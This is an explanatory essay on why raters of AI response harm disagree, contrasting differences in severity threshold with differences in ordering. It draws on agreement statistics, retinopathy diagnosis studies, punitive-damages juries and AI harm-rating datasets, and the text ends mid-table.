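# When raters agree on which AI response is more harmful but disagree on which are unsafe

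## Two ways raters can disagree about harm

Companies that build AI chat systems, and researchers who study them, ask raters to judge how harmful the systems' responses are. A rater ("annotator" in many papers) can be a person or a language model. Two raters often reach different verdicts on the same response. They may rank responses the same way from least to most harmful, and differ only in how much harm they accept before they call a response unsafe. Or they may disagree about which responses are more harmful.

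Developers build on these verdicts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and a reward score reinforces the better ones. One grader model scores each response for safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. A response that severely violates the content policy scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation keeps part of its reward. Such a scheme requires deciding both where violations begin and which violations are worse. Other developers use human verdicts to train filters. For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues had more than 70 crowdworkers judge a chat model's answers, then trained a moderation model on the results. Developers also use verdicts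 to check automatic tests. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), three trained annotators read 1,320 responses to check whether LlamaGuard, an automatic grader, was accurate enough to grade a set of 560,170.

### Three forms of judgment

The MLCommons annotators gave absolute labels. An absolute label is a judgment of one response alone, as safe or unsafe.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two responses is more harmful. Jigsaw, a team at Google, used comparisons in a public competition on toxic Wikipedia comments. It reasoned that people find single comments hard to judge and each person "may have their own bar for toxicity", whereas picking the worse of two comments is much easier. When neither comment is toxic, however, people often choose at random.

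Comparisons also get noisy when two items are close in severity. The team behind *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) asked five annotators to pick the riskier item in each of 600 pairs that a safety model had already scored. The annotators' most common choice matched the model's order in 34.4% of the pairs with nearly equal scores and in 96.6% of the pairs with the widest gaps. (Annotators could also answer "equal risk", which explains a good part of the low figure.)

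Comparing two responses shows which one a rater considers more harmful only if the question is about harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose which of two medical answers was better overall and separately rated each answer's harmlessness from -2 to +2. The model with the highest preference score got a failing harmlessness rating 18% of the time. Length, clarity and completeness all affect overall preference, so it is poor evidence of how raters rank harm.

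A graded rating is a judgment of one response on a scale with several ordered steps. When Yuan and colleagues checked their results with human reviewers, the reviewers rated each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) by their own judgment, without seeing OpenAI's policy, and the researchers counted 2 or more as "safe". A cutoff like this turns a graded rating into an absolute label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) also reduces a four-point scale for harmful prompts to two values, and cites as support that its annotators mostly differed by one step. This is weaker support than it looks, because any cutoff falls between two neighbouring steps, and a one-step difference there becomes a full disagreement between safe and harmful.

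Some projects combine safety labels with rankings. Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe and then rank the answers by harmlessness, with every safe answer required to rank above every unsafe one. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), people and language models ranked three responses at a time but gave 0 to any response they found harmless. A score of 1 marks the least harmful response in the set "1, 2, 3" and the most harmful in "0, 0, 1". The score combines two judgments that are worth separating: whether a response is harmful at all and how it ranks against the others.

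### Severity, ordering and threshold

Severity is how harmful a response is, on a continuous scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure severity directly, so researchers have to infer it from what raters do. A rater's ordering is their ranking of responses from least to most harmful. A rater's threshold is the severity above which they call a response unsafe. Strict raters have lower thresholds than lenient raters, so they call more responses unsafe.

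One line connects these terms. A rater says "unsafe" when severity plus random error exceeds that rater's threshold:

$$s_i + e_{ij} > t_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of response $i$, $t_j$ is the threshold of rater $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the error in that one judgment. The error covers misclicks, lapses of attention, and inconsistency on borderline cases. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same rater may answer differently when shown the same borderline comment twice. The error hardly ever changes the verdict on a response far from the threshold, but the verdict on a response right at the threshold is close to a coin toss.

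The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and has since been applied to radar operators, medical diagnosis and policing. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), by researchers at Facebook, applies it to the people who label content for moderation. The paper stresses that this is a model of behaviour and does not suppose that a labeller could state a numerical threshold if asked. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) likewise gives each annotator a number for strictness, and estimates it separately from the harmfulness of the comments.

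Graded ratings use the same line with more thresholds. A rater who uses a scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, one for each step up.

The line gives every rater the same $s_i$, which is a strong assumption. Mishra and colleagues relax it by giving each rater their own perceived severity, $s_{ij}$. They assume that underlying severity is still the main influence on every rater, and that greater severity always raises the judgment. If perception only stretches or shifts the common scale, raters still put the responses in the same order. But if $s_{ij}$ can vary freely between raters, two of them may order the same responses differently, and then no adjustment of thresholds will reconcile them.

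### Three raters and five responses

In a simple example with no random error, five responses, A to E, rise in severity from 1 to 5. Rater P calls a response unsafe if its severity is above 1.5, while rater Q does so only above 4.5. Rater R sees harm differently and orders the responses, from least to most harmful, as C, A, B, E, D. R is as strict as P and calls only C safe.

| Response | Severity for P and Q | P | Q | R |
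|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| B | 2 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| C | 3 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| D | 4 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| E | 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Five responses make ten pairs. P and Q agree on which response is more harmful in all ten pairs, but they give the same absolute label to only two of the five responses. P and R give the same label to three of the five, but R reverses P's order in three of the ten pairs (A and C, B and C, D and E). By raw label agreement, R is closer to P than Q is, even though Q ranks all five responses in the same order as P.

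Part of the trouble is chance. P and R both flag four responses out of five, and two raters who flag that often will match a good deal whatever they think. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two raters match and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match if each kept their own rate of flagging but scattered the flags at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For P and R, $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, worse than chance. For P and Q, $p_e$ is 0.32 and kappa is about 0.12.

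Correcting for chance also changes real figures considerably. Ji and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, neither corrected for chance. If every worker had flagged answers at the dataset's overall rate of about 55%, chance alone would have produced 51% agreement on labels, so kappa would be about 0.63. For comparisons, chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.22. Each comparison was between answers to the same prompt, which may be similarly harmful, so it would be rash to conclude that these workers disagreed more about ordering than about labels.

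By kappa, Q is again closer to P than R is, but kappa does not distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Q and R match on only two of the five labels, C and E, and their kappa is 0.12, the same as for P and Q. This is the highest kappa two raters can reach when one flags four of five responses and the other flags one. P and Q therefore agree as well as their thresholds allow, though a reader who saw only the kappa would call their agreement poor.

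Comparing how two raters order responses requires a rank correlation, which measures how closely the orderings match, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). The simplest is Kendall's, which is the number of pairs the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

| Raters | Same label | Kappa | Pairs in same order | Rank correlation |
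|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| P and R | 3 of 5 | −0.25 | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Q and R | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |

Mishra and colleagues object that correlations of this kind can be high even when one rater uses the whole rating scale and the other uses only part of it. This is a defect for them because they want to find raters who use the scale well. But it makes these correlations well suited to distinguishing how raters rank responses by harm from where they set the threshold for calling a response unsafe.

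### Why the difference matters

P and Q rank the responses the same way but disagree about how harmful a response must be to count as unsafe. A developer can settle this by choosing a threshold, and both raters will still accept the ranking whichever threshold the developer chooses. P and R disagree about what harm is. R labels A unsafe and C safe, but P thinks C is more harmful than A, so no threshold on P's scale can reproduce R's labels.

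R may be rating carefully and in good faith. Suppose D describes a very grave harm that almost no reader could bring about, and E a moderate harm that many readers could. A rater who looks mainly at the worst case will rank D as more harmful, while one who looks mainly at likelihood will rank E as more harmful. Yuan and colleagues use a four-level harm scale that combines worst-case severity with likelihood, so the scale's definitions determine how their grader should weigh the two. Raters who use their own judgment each have to decide how to weigh them.

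Pooling the labels can make things worse. Jigsaw earlier used a majority vote to handle raters' different thresholds, and concedes that this discards meaningful information. A vote among P, Q and R passes A and C and flags B, D and E. But P and Q both think C is worse than B, so no threshold on their shared ordering could pass C and flag B. A threshold on R's ordering could. The result therefore fits the lone dissenter's idea of harm, though nobody knew they were voting on what counts as more harmful.

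Published figures often don't separate the two kinds of disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a test of AI responses on mental health, expert raters disagreed most about responses that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.598 points on the rating scale, against 0.461 for ADHD). The paper suggests that the experts probably had different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive a response should be. Different tolerances would make the experts like P and Q. Different views on directiveness could easily make them like P and R, since one clinician may think a firm response is the safest and another may think it is the most dangerous. The average deviation does not show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

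*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, comes closer to separating the two kinds of disagreement. Its four annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When they labeled individual responses as harmful or safe, their kappa averaged only 0.31. This looks a lot like P and Q, except that the ranking is of whole categories of prompts and the labels are of single responses. People who agree that one category is worse than another may still disagree about which of two responses within it is more harmful.

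There are two views of why raters disagree in most cases. One is that they largely agree on how to rank responses by harm but differ in their thresholds for calling a response unsafe. The other is that they disagree about which response is worse. The two views differ on four questions: what can be learned from pairwise comparisons and from absolute labels, given that a comparison doesn't show the rater's threshold; how to estimate each rater's threshold; whether that threshold stays the same across topics, instructions and time; and whose threshold should decide what counts as unsafe.

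## The view that raters share an ordering and differ in their thresholds

If raters share an ordering and differ only in their thresholds, those who give conflicting labels should still agree on which of two responses is more harmful. A strict rater should be strict on nearly everything. Most conflicting labels should be on moderately harmful responses, because strict and lenient raters alike pass trivial harms and flag grave ones.

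The most direct test comes from medicine, where researchers had the same experts both classify a set of images and compare them in pairs.

### Plus disease in premature infants

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the retina in premature infants that can damage their sight. Doctors screen for it by looking at the blood vessels at the back of the eye. If the vessels are wide and twisted enough, the infant has "plus disease", which often leads doctors to treat. The grade below plus is "preplus", and the lowest is "normal". The diagnosis is therefore a graded rating with two thresholds, one between normal and preplus and one between preplus and plus.

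Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked six experts, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, to classify 34 images and to compare them in pairs. The researchers turned the comparisons into rankings with Elo ratings, a method from chess. An image gains points when an expert picks it as the more severe of two, and gains more if the other image had a high rating.

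The experts agreed poorly on diagnoses. Their mean weighted kappa was 0.27, and pairs of experts ranged from 0.06, barely above chance, to 0.63. Weighted kappa treats a one-step difference, such as normal against preplus, as a smaller disagreement than normal against plus. Their rankings were much closer, with a mean correlation of 0.84 and a range from 0.74 to 0.93. Kappa and correlation measure different things, so dividing one mean by the other doesn't show how much better the experts agreed on order than on diagnosis, but even the two least similar rankings matched closely.

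The researchers also ranked the images by their average diagnosis, and this ranking correlated at 0.92 with the one from comparisons. That fits the threshold view, because averaging largely cancels out differences in how strict the experts are. But it would also cancel out differences in how they order the images, so the correlation is weak evidence of how any one expert ranks them.

Experts and non-experts both compared images from a larger set of 100. The non-experts were three physicians and two people who were not physicians. The mean correlation between graders was 0.97, and no pair of graders fell below 0.95, so graders evidently don't need to be specialists to see which vessels are worse. This supports the idea of a shared ordering, but it also limits how far the result carries over to AI responses. A vessel's width and twist are visible in the image. To judge how harmful a response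 is, a rater has to imagine who might read it and what they might do next, and raters can differ more about that.

The comparisons alone don't show that each expert has their own threshold. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) looked for such thresholds in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a companion paper with the same main title. Eight experts classified sets of 100 and 34 images, and the researchers checked each diagnosis against a reference that combined three image graders' verdicts with the clinical examination findings. Each expert matched the reference on between 80% and 94% of the 100 images, but on only 29% to 79% of the 34.

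The researchers then ranked the images by severity. Each expert's diagnoses leaned consistently in one direction, as they would if every expert had their own cut points for preplus and plus. So the expert who matched the reference on just 29% of the images may have ordered them quite well but used unusual cut points. However, the researchers measured severity by the experts' own average diagnosis. Each expert contributed an eighth of that average, which makes all of them look slightly more consistent than they are.

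Campbell and colleagues also fitted a two-way analysis of variance. In its simplest form, this model predicts each diagnosis by adding one number for the image to another for the expert:

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + r_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is expert $j$'s diagnosis of image $i$, expressed as a number, and $m$ is the overall average. The image's severity is $a_i$, the expert's strictness is $b_j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the remainder. In this model, experts can differ in strictness, but they order the images the same way except for differences due to the remainder.

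The model accounted for 82% of the variance on the 100 images and 66% on the 34. The rest includes random error and the coarseness of a three-step scale as well as any disagreement over order, so disputes over order explain at most about a third of the variation in diagnoses on the harder set. They could still make up a large part of the disagreement between experts, because the 66% includes both differences between images and differences between experts, and most of it may come from the images.

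Even so, *SmartPlus*, a later paper on computer-based diagnosis, still attributes the variability among experts mainly to different cut points. It therefore replaces the three categories with a continuous severity score, as both 2016 papers had suggested.

### The Norwegian follow-up

If doctors have different thresholds for plus disease, an infant might be treated in one place but not in another. This was a concern in Norway, where one region treated more infants than known risk factors could explain. According to The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026), Austeng and colleagues recruited all 15 ophthalmologists in the country who make these treatment decisions independently, from five treatment centers. The doctors classified 180 images as normal, preplus or plus, and the researchers included 30 repeated images to check each doctor's consistency.

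Doctors' agreement was high on clearly normal images and on clear plus disease, but lower on borderline images on either side of preplus. On a nine-level severity score from an AI system, the largest discrepancies were around the scores where one category changes to the next, as the threshold view predicts. But doctors who ranked the middling images differently would also disagree there, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether doctors differed in their rankings or their thresholds.

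The center in the region with the most treatment did not have a low threshold for plus disease. If anything, it diagnosed plus disease less often than the Norwegian and American reference standards did. Overall disagreement was also low, and the researchers concluded that it probably does not explain the regional differences in treatment. However, the doctors knew about those differences beforehand, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the study left out the stage of the disease, which also influences treatment. So even where doctors have different thresholds for a label, those thresholds may not determine how they treat patients.

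Norwegian doctors called fewer images preplus or plus, on average, than the American reference standard. Doctors across a whole country can apparently share a slightly lenient threshold. In that case, a study confined to one country would find good agreement and miss the difference in thresholds.

### Jurors who agree on outrage but not on dollars

Judging a wrongdoer is closer to judging an AI response than measuring blood vessels is. In the United States, a jury can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are added to compensation. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) presented personal-injury cases to people eligible for jury service. The respondents largely agreed on how outrageous the defendants' behavior was and how severe the punishment should be, but the sums of money they named were erratic.

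*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same research for lawyers. The researchers used a computer to assemble juries from the answers of 899 people, including juries that were all white, all black, all poor, all wealthy, all old or all young. The members never met, and each jury's verdict was its median member's answer. These juries were likely to rank the cases in much the same way.

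Respondents rated outrage and punishment on a short, bounded scale. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes one that runs from 0, "completely acceptable", to 6, "absolutely outrageous". In his examples of dollar awards, a group that rated a defendant's conduct 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, and a group that rated it 6 might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. One jury could therefore award a tenth as much for worse conduct as another jury awarded for milder conduct.

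Psychologists call this problem "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point that fixes what some number on a scale means. If people rate the loudness of noises with any number from zero upward, one person may call a noise 10 and another may call it 500, though they hear the same thing. If you tell both of them that a certain noise counts as 100, their numbers come much closer together. An upper limit and a few verbal descriptions also help. Dollars have no upper limit, and courts give jurors no reference case, so each juror has to invent a modulus.

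If one juror's awards were always ten times another's, the two would rank every case alike, and the logarithms of their awards would differ by a constant. That would be much like a difference in strictness. Sunstein and colleagues accept other researchers' finding that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, though they add that defendants have to pay the dollar amount, not its logarithm.

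A dollar award is only partly comparable to a safe-or-unsafe label, however. Jurors who award $1 million and $10 million may agree entirely that the defendant deserves punishment. They differ on the amount because each has to invent a scale for converting degrees of outrage into dollars. A rater doesn't need such a scale to decide whether a response falls above or below a single threshold.

The jurors' answers on the short scale make a better comparison, and they give the threshold view mixed support. The groups of jurors agreed on the ratings themselves as well as on the ranking. If raters of AI responses were like that, they would share thresholds as well as an ordering, and there would be little disagreement left to explain. But Sunstein and colleagues add in a footnote that people agreed more on how to rank the cases than on the absolute numbers, which is the direction the threshold view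 predicts.

Using groups also hides differences between individuals. Combining twelve people's answers shrinks the effect of each person's strictness to roughly a third of its usual size, and does the same to the effect of each person's own way of ranking the responses. So two groups of twelve can produce nearly identical rankings even when no two of their members would.

Discussion can change the ratings again. In a later experiment with about 3,000 people, which Sunstein describes, juries of six first rated punishment privately from 0 to 8 and then had to agree on a verdict. Discussion made the verdict lighter than the members' median rating when they favored a light punishment, and more severe when they favored a severe one. In a case about a defective yacht, for example, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. This pattern spreads the ratings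 out without obviously changing the order of the cases, so people who judge harm similarly can still end up stricter or more lenient than they started.

These experiments covered a narrow range of wrongs. Sunstein and colleagues restrict their 1997 conclusions to product liability, and they leave open whether people would agree as well about sexual harassment or racial discrimination, which are nearer to what raters of AI responses often have to judge. (Exxon paid for the 1997 study. The authors state that it bears no responsibility for their conclusions.)

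### Harm ratings for eight AI models

Direct evidence on AI responses is harder to interpret. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports 82,256 harm ratings of responses from eight models that accept images as well as text. The models were older and newer releases from the GPT, Claude, Pixtral and Qwen families. Professional red teamers, who try to provoke harmful responses, wrote the 726 prompts. Seventeen annotators rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), without knowing which model had produced a response.

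When two annotators disagreed, they most often differed by one step and hardly ever by the whole scale. The most common disagreement was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Ford and colleagues conclude that the annotators largely agreed on severity and had no fundamental disagreement about how to interpret it.

Different thresholds would produce one-step disagreements, but so could different orderings. Suppose one annotator rates response A as 1 and response B as 2, while another rates A as 2 and B as 1. They differ by only one step on each response, yet they disagree about which is worse.

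The uneven use of the scale also makes one-step disagreements likely. Annotators gave GPT-5's responses a 1 in 73% of ratings and a 2 in another 14%. Shuffling those ratings at random among the responses would still leave about 53% of disagreements one step apart. One-step disagreements are evidence for a shared scale only to the extent that their share exceeds 53%.

Nor do the study's measures of agreement settle the matter. Here are the figures for four of the eight models:

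| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 4 or 5 | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 4% | 9% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 11% | 29% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 11% | 4% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 14% | 5% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2 both correct for chance, and both can give partial credit for near misses. Yet for GPT-5 one is 0.28 and the other is 0.93. Alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if the same ratings were shuffled among the responses, $D_e$:

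$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When nearly all the ratings are 1 or 2, shuffling them produces little disagreement, so $D_e$ is small. A modest amount of real disagreement is then enough to lower alpha.

AC2 estimates chance agreement differently, which is easiest to see when near misses get no credit. GPT-5's annotators gave exactly the same rating 62% of the time. Shuffling their ratings would produce a match about 56.5% of the time, and correcting for that leaves agreement of only 0.12. Gwet's method instead divides the remaining 43.5% by four (one less than the number of steps on the scale), which gives a chance match of 10.9% and a corrected agreement of 0.57. The two results differ only because of how chance is estimated, and partial credit for near misses raises both.

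Alpha can be high even when the distribution of ratings is uneven. GPT-4o's responses got a 1 as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but alpha for GPT-4o was 0.94. Few of its responses got a 2, and more got a 4 or 5. About 63% of its ratings went to flat refusals, which are easy to recognize and which annotators marked separately. GPT-4o's responses seem to have been mostly clear-cut, while more of GPT-5's were on the border between harmless and mildly harmful. Neither coefficient shows whether the annotators ranked those borderline responses in the same order.

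Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with one number for each annotator's strictness. An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had about 1.8 times the odds of giving a harmful rating. Prompts varied more, with a corresponding factor of about 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that the fit did not fully converge, so these figures are provisional. A model of this kind also assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict on every prompt, so it can estimate how much annotators differ in strictness but cannot test whether they share an ordering.

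### Does the shared ordering hold for middling cases?

Almost anyone will rate instructions for making nerve gas as more harmful than a rude joke. If a set contains many pairs like this, raters' rankings will correlate highly even if they disagree about every close call, and the close calls are where their labels conflict.

Suppose there are thirty responses: ten plainly harmless, ten middling and ten plainly harmful. Two raters agree on which group each response belongs to, but their orderings within each group are unrelated. Of the 435 possible pairs, 300 combine responses from different groups, and the raters agree on the order of all of these. They agree on about half of the other 135. Kendall's correlation is then 300/435, or 0.69. Spearman's correlation, which compares the position of each response in the two rankings, is about 0.89. Two raters can therefore have a correlation as high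 as the eye experts' 0.84 even if their orderings of the middling cases are unrelated.

Raters get worse at comparing cases as the cases get closer together, as the SafeAtlas-VL annotators did. The two sets of eye images suggest the same. The set of 34 was evidently harder, since experts matched the reference diagnosis on far fewer of its images. Rankings of those images correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the set of 100. The comparison is rough because the two sets did not have all the same graders.

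Expert agreement can vary widely between images. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* describes how 22 experts classified several images. All 22 diagnosed plus disease in one image. On another, 11 chose plus, 10 chose preplus and one was undecided. On a third, 3 chose plus, 9 preplus and 9 neither, and one was undecided. Including the unanimous image will raise any rank correlation, but the disputed images are the ones that matter for judging whether the experts share an ordering. The votes don't show whether the experts would have agreed on which of those two was worse.

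A correlation for the disputed cases alone would answer the objection. The eye experts' correlations of 0.84 and 0.97 both cover whole sets of images. The Norwegian results show where diagnoses conflict, but not how the doctors would rank the images in the grey zones. Ford and colleagues don't report how individual annotators ranked responses, but their results do show that a narrow range of severity can lower measured agreement. Annotators gave identical ratings more often to GPT-5's responses than to Pixtral Large's, but alpha was less than half as high for GPT-5 because 87% of its ratings were 1 or 2.

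A good reply to the objection is that clear-cut cases raise kappa too. Say each rater flags fifteen of the same thirty responses, made up of the ten plainly harmful ones and five of the middling ones. Their orderings of the middling responses are unrelated, so they agree on only half of those labels on average. They still give the same label to an average of 25 of the 30 responses, and their kappa is 0.67. If they instead rank all thirty responses identically, but one rater flags 23 and the other flags 10, they match on only 17 labels and kappa falls to 0.26.

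So disagreement about middling cases can't easily explain why the eye experts' labels differed so much while their rankings were so similar. (Their weighted kappa covers three categories, so the numbers don't carry over exactly.) Thresholds that are far apart can explain it, and so can thresholds that shift from one image to the next, because these shifts make labels less consistent without affecting comparisons. Campbell and colleagues found that each expert leaned consistently in one direction, which favors the first explanation.

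This makes the threshold view a strong explanation of the eye studies as a whole, but reversals among the middling images could still be common. Some would be random error, and researchers could estimate how many by showing raters the disputed pairs twice. A rater who changes their answer was probably guessing, while one who disagrees with the other raters both times orders the two images differently.

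## The view that raters disagree about which response is worse

On the other view, raters often disagree about which of two responses is worse, and their disagreements follow patterns. If so, the same raters should consistently rank certain kinds of content as more or less harmful than other raters do.

### Why people might rank harms differently

People may consider different things when they judge harm. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for bias, violence and sexual content, then analyzed the raters' 5,372 comments. Many raters also objected to distorted faces, poor image quality, or a picture that didn't match its prompt.

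One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful. Some wrote that it showed a man covered in blood, while another pointed out that it was described as paint. A rater who goes by how the image looks might rank it as more harmful than a demeaning stereotype, while one who goes by the prompt might rank it as less harmful.

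Raters also have to decide whose harm to rate. Wang and colleagues asked each person how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it. Raters thought the harm to others was greater, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. When raters are asked only "how harmful is this?", each has to choose which of the two questions to answer.

Comments like these explain how rankings could differ, but they don't show that rankings do differ, since people who notice different things can still arrive at the same order. (A third of the raters also left no comments.)

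*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to supporting this view. It surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but countries differed significantly over which content was more severe. So people in different countries used the scale in much the same way but put different content at the top and bottom of it. The threshold view predicts roughly the opposite, that people will rank content similarly but use the scale differently.

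Random error is unlikely to explain why the countries' rankings differed, because averaging within a country also cancels most individual slips. The differences could still be small, since a survey of this size can detect small ones. The mild items sit close together on an exponential curve, so a small difference in opinion can swap two of them. By contrast, the four annotators in DisaBench ranked categories of harm almost identically, but four people working on one test are likely to differ less than the populations of eight countries.

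### Measuring raters without a common scale

Mishra and colleagues state this view most fully, declining to assume that all raters share a scale. Their formal model doesn't quite go that far, because underlying severity moves every rater's judgment in the same direction, so raters could reverse the order of two responses only by chance. When interpreting their results, however, they allow that a rater's perceptions may be almost unrelated to the standard of comparison.

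That standard is a set of safe-or-unsafe labels, which the paper calls the reference. For a rater who scores images from 0 to 4, the researchers then check whether higher scores mean a higher chance of a real violation, and whether violations get higher scores than everything else.

Monotonic precision area answers the question about higher scores. For each score $s$, the researchers take all the images to which the rater gave that score and find the share $p_s$ that the reference labels as violations. They then compare each score with every lower score:

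$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \left( p_s - \max_{j \le i} p_j \right)$$

A score adds to the total if its share of violations is higher than the highest share found up to that lower score, and subtracts if its share is lower. The researchers sum $Y(s)$ over all scores and divide by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a five-step scale. They count a negative result as 0 and skip any score the rater never used.

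Weighted recall area answers the question about separating violations from the rest:

$$\sum_{s} P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{violation})$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe image. Ties count as failures.

Unlike a rank correlation, the precision area depends on how much of the scale a rater uses, so a low value may not mean that the rater orders the responses differently.

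### Perfect ordering with a low score

Suppose ten images are numbered from 1 to 10 by increasing severity, and a reference standard classes images 6 to 10 as violations. Four raters score them. W, X and Y never give a milder image a higher score than a worse one. Z agrees with the reference about which five images are violations but ranks the images within each half in reverse.

| Rater | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Precision area | Recall area |
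|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X | none | none | none | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Y | none | none | none | 1, 2 | 3 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Z | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1 | 8, 9, 10 | 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

W's scores of 3 and 4 contain only violations, and the lower scores contain none. Scores 3 and 4 each contribute 3 points, for the full 6. X separates violations from safe images just as well but uses only two scores, so the only available comparison is between 3 and 4, and X can earn at most 1 point out of 6. X's precision area is therefore 0.17, even though W and X do not differ in ordering.

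Y is stricter than X and has low values on both measures. Y gives three safe images the same top score as the violations, and the recall area counts those ties as failures. A rater who picked scores at random from the whole scale would average 0.40 on recall area, the same as Y. Mishra and colleagues take low values on both measures as a sign that a rater's perception of severity doesn't match the reference, but that would be wrong for Y.

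Z shows that the opposite mistake is also possible. Both areas are perfect even though the rank correlation between Z's ordering and the numbering is only 0.11, because a single safe-or-unsafe label doesn't capture the order within each half. The paper's references are finer than this label and would reveal some of Z's reversals.

The researchers list unused scores as one possible cause of a low precision area and recommend checking how a rater's scores are distributed. When they simulated raters lowering a proportion of their scores, the recall area dropped but the precision area hardly changed. So raters can differ somewhat in strictness without much effect on the precision area, as long as they keep using the whole scale. The simulations did not include a rater like X.

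### Results for groups of raters

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to two datasets. In one, people from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender, such as Latinx men of Generation Z, scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The researchers used two references. For the first, five trained experts labeled each image safe or unsafe, following written guidelines. The second came from the crowd, excluding the group being evaluated. The researchers converted the crowd's scores into safe-or-unsafe labels at each of the four possible cutoffs and averaged the results.

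Measured against the experts, the Latinx and East Asian groups consistently had the lowest precision areas, while their recall areas were comparable to those of the other groups. X shows the same pattern in the example. But unused scores can't fully explain this, at least for East Asian raters. Although they did use the middle of the scale, when the researchers combined all the East Asian raters, the share of violations under the experts' guidelines did not rise consistently as the score went from 1 to 3.

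One explanation is that East Asian raters rank middling images differently from the experts. Another is that a group's scores come from many people with different thresholds. The paper lists every rating for one image, generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Its 35 raters used every score from 0 to 4, and 25 of the 30 groups had only one rater for it. In Wang and colleagues' study, which recruited the same 30 kinds of rater, each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images. If the ratings here were divided similarly, a group's scores for different images came from different people.

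Differences in strictness within a group could be enough to change how its scores rank the images. Suppose a strict member gives a mild image a 3, and a lenient member gives a worse image a 1. The group would then appear to rank the two images in the wrong order, though both members would agree on the order if they saw both. East Asian and Latinx raters also agreed less within their own group (0.233 and 0.245) than raters in the three other ethnic groups did (0.257 to 0.268). The differences are small, but they fit this explanation.

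Other results are harder to explain by thresholds. Against the crowd reference, the groups with the lowest values were Black, rather than Latinx and East Asian as before, and they were lowest on both measures. Both tests used the same scores from Black raters, so if they had done badly against the crowd only because of how they used the scale, they should have done badly against the experts too, and they didn't. Black raters seem to rank the images differently from the rest of the crowd, in a way that is closer to the experts' guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover violations from the perspective of historically marginalized groups, while the crowd's collective judgment may miss them.

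Results by type of violation point the same way. Here are the precision areas against the expert reference for four of the ethnic groups:

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
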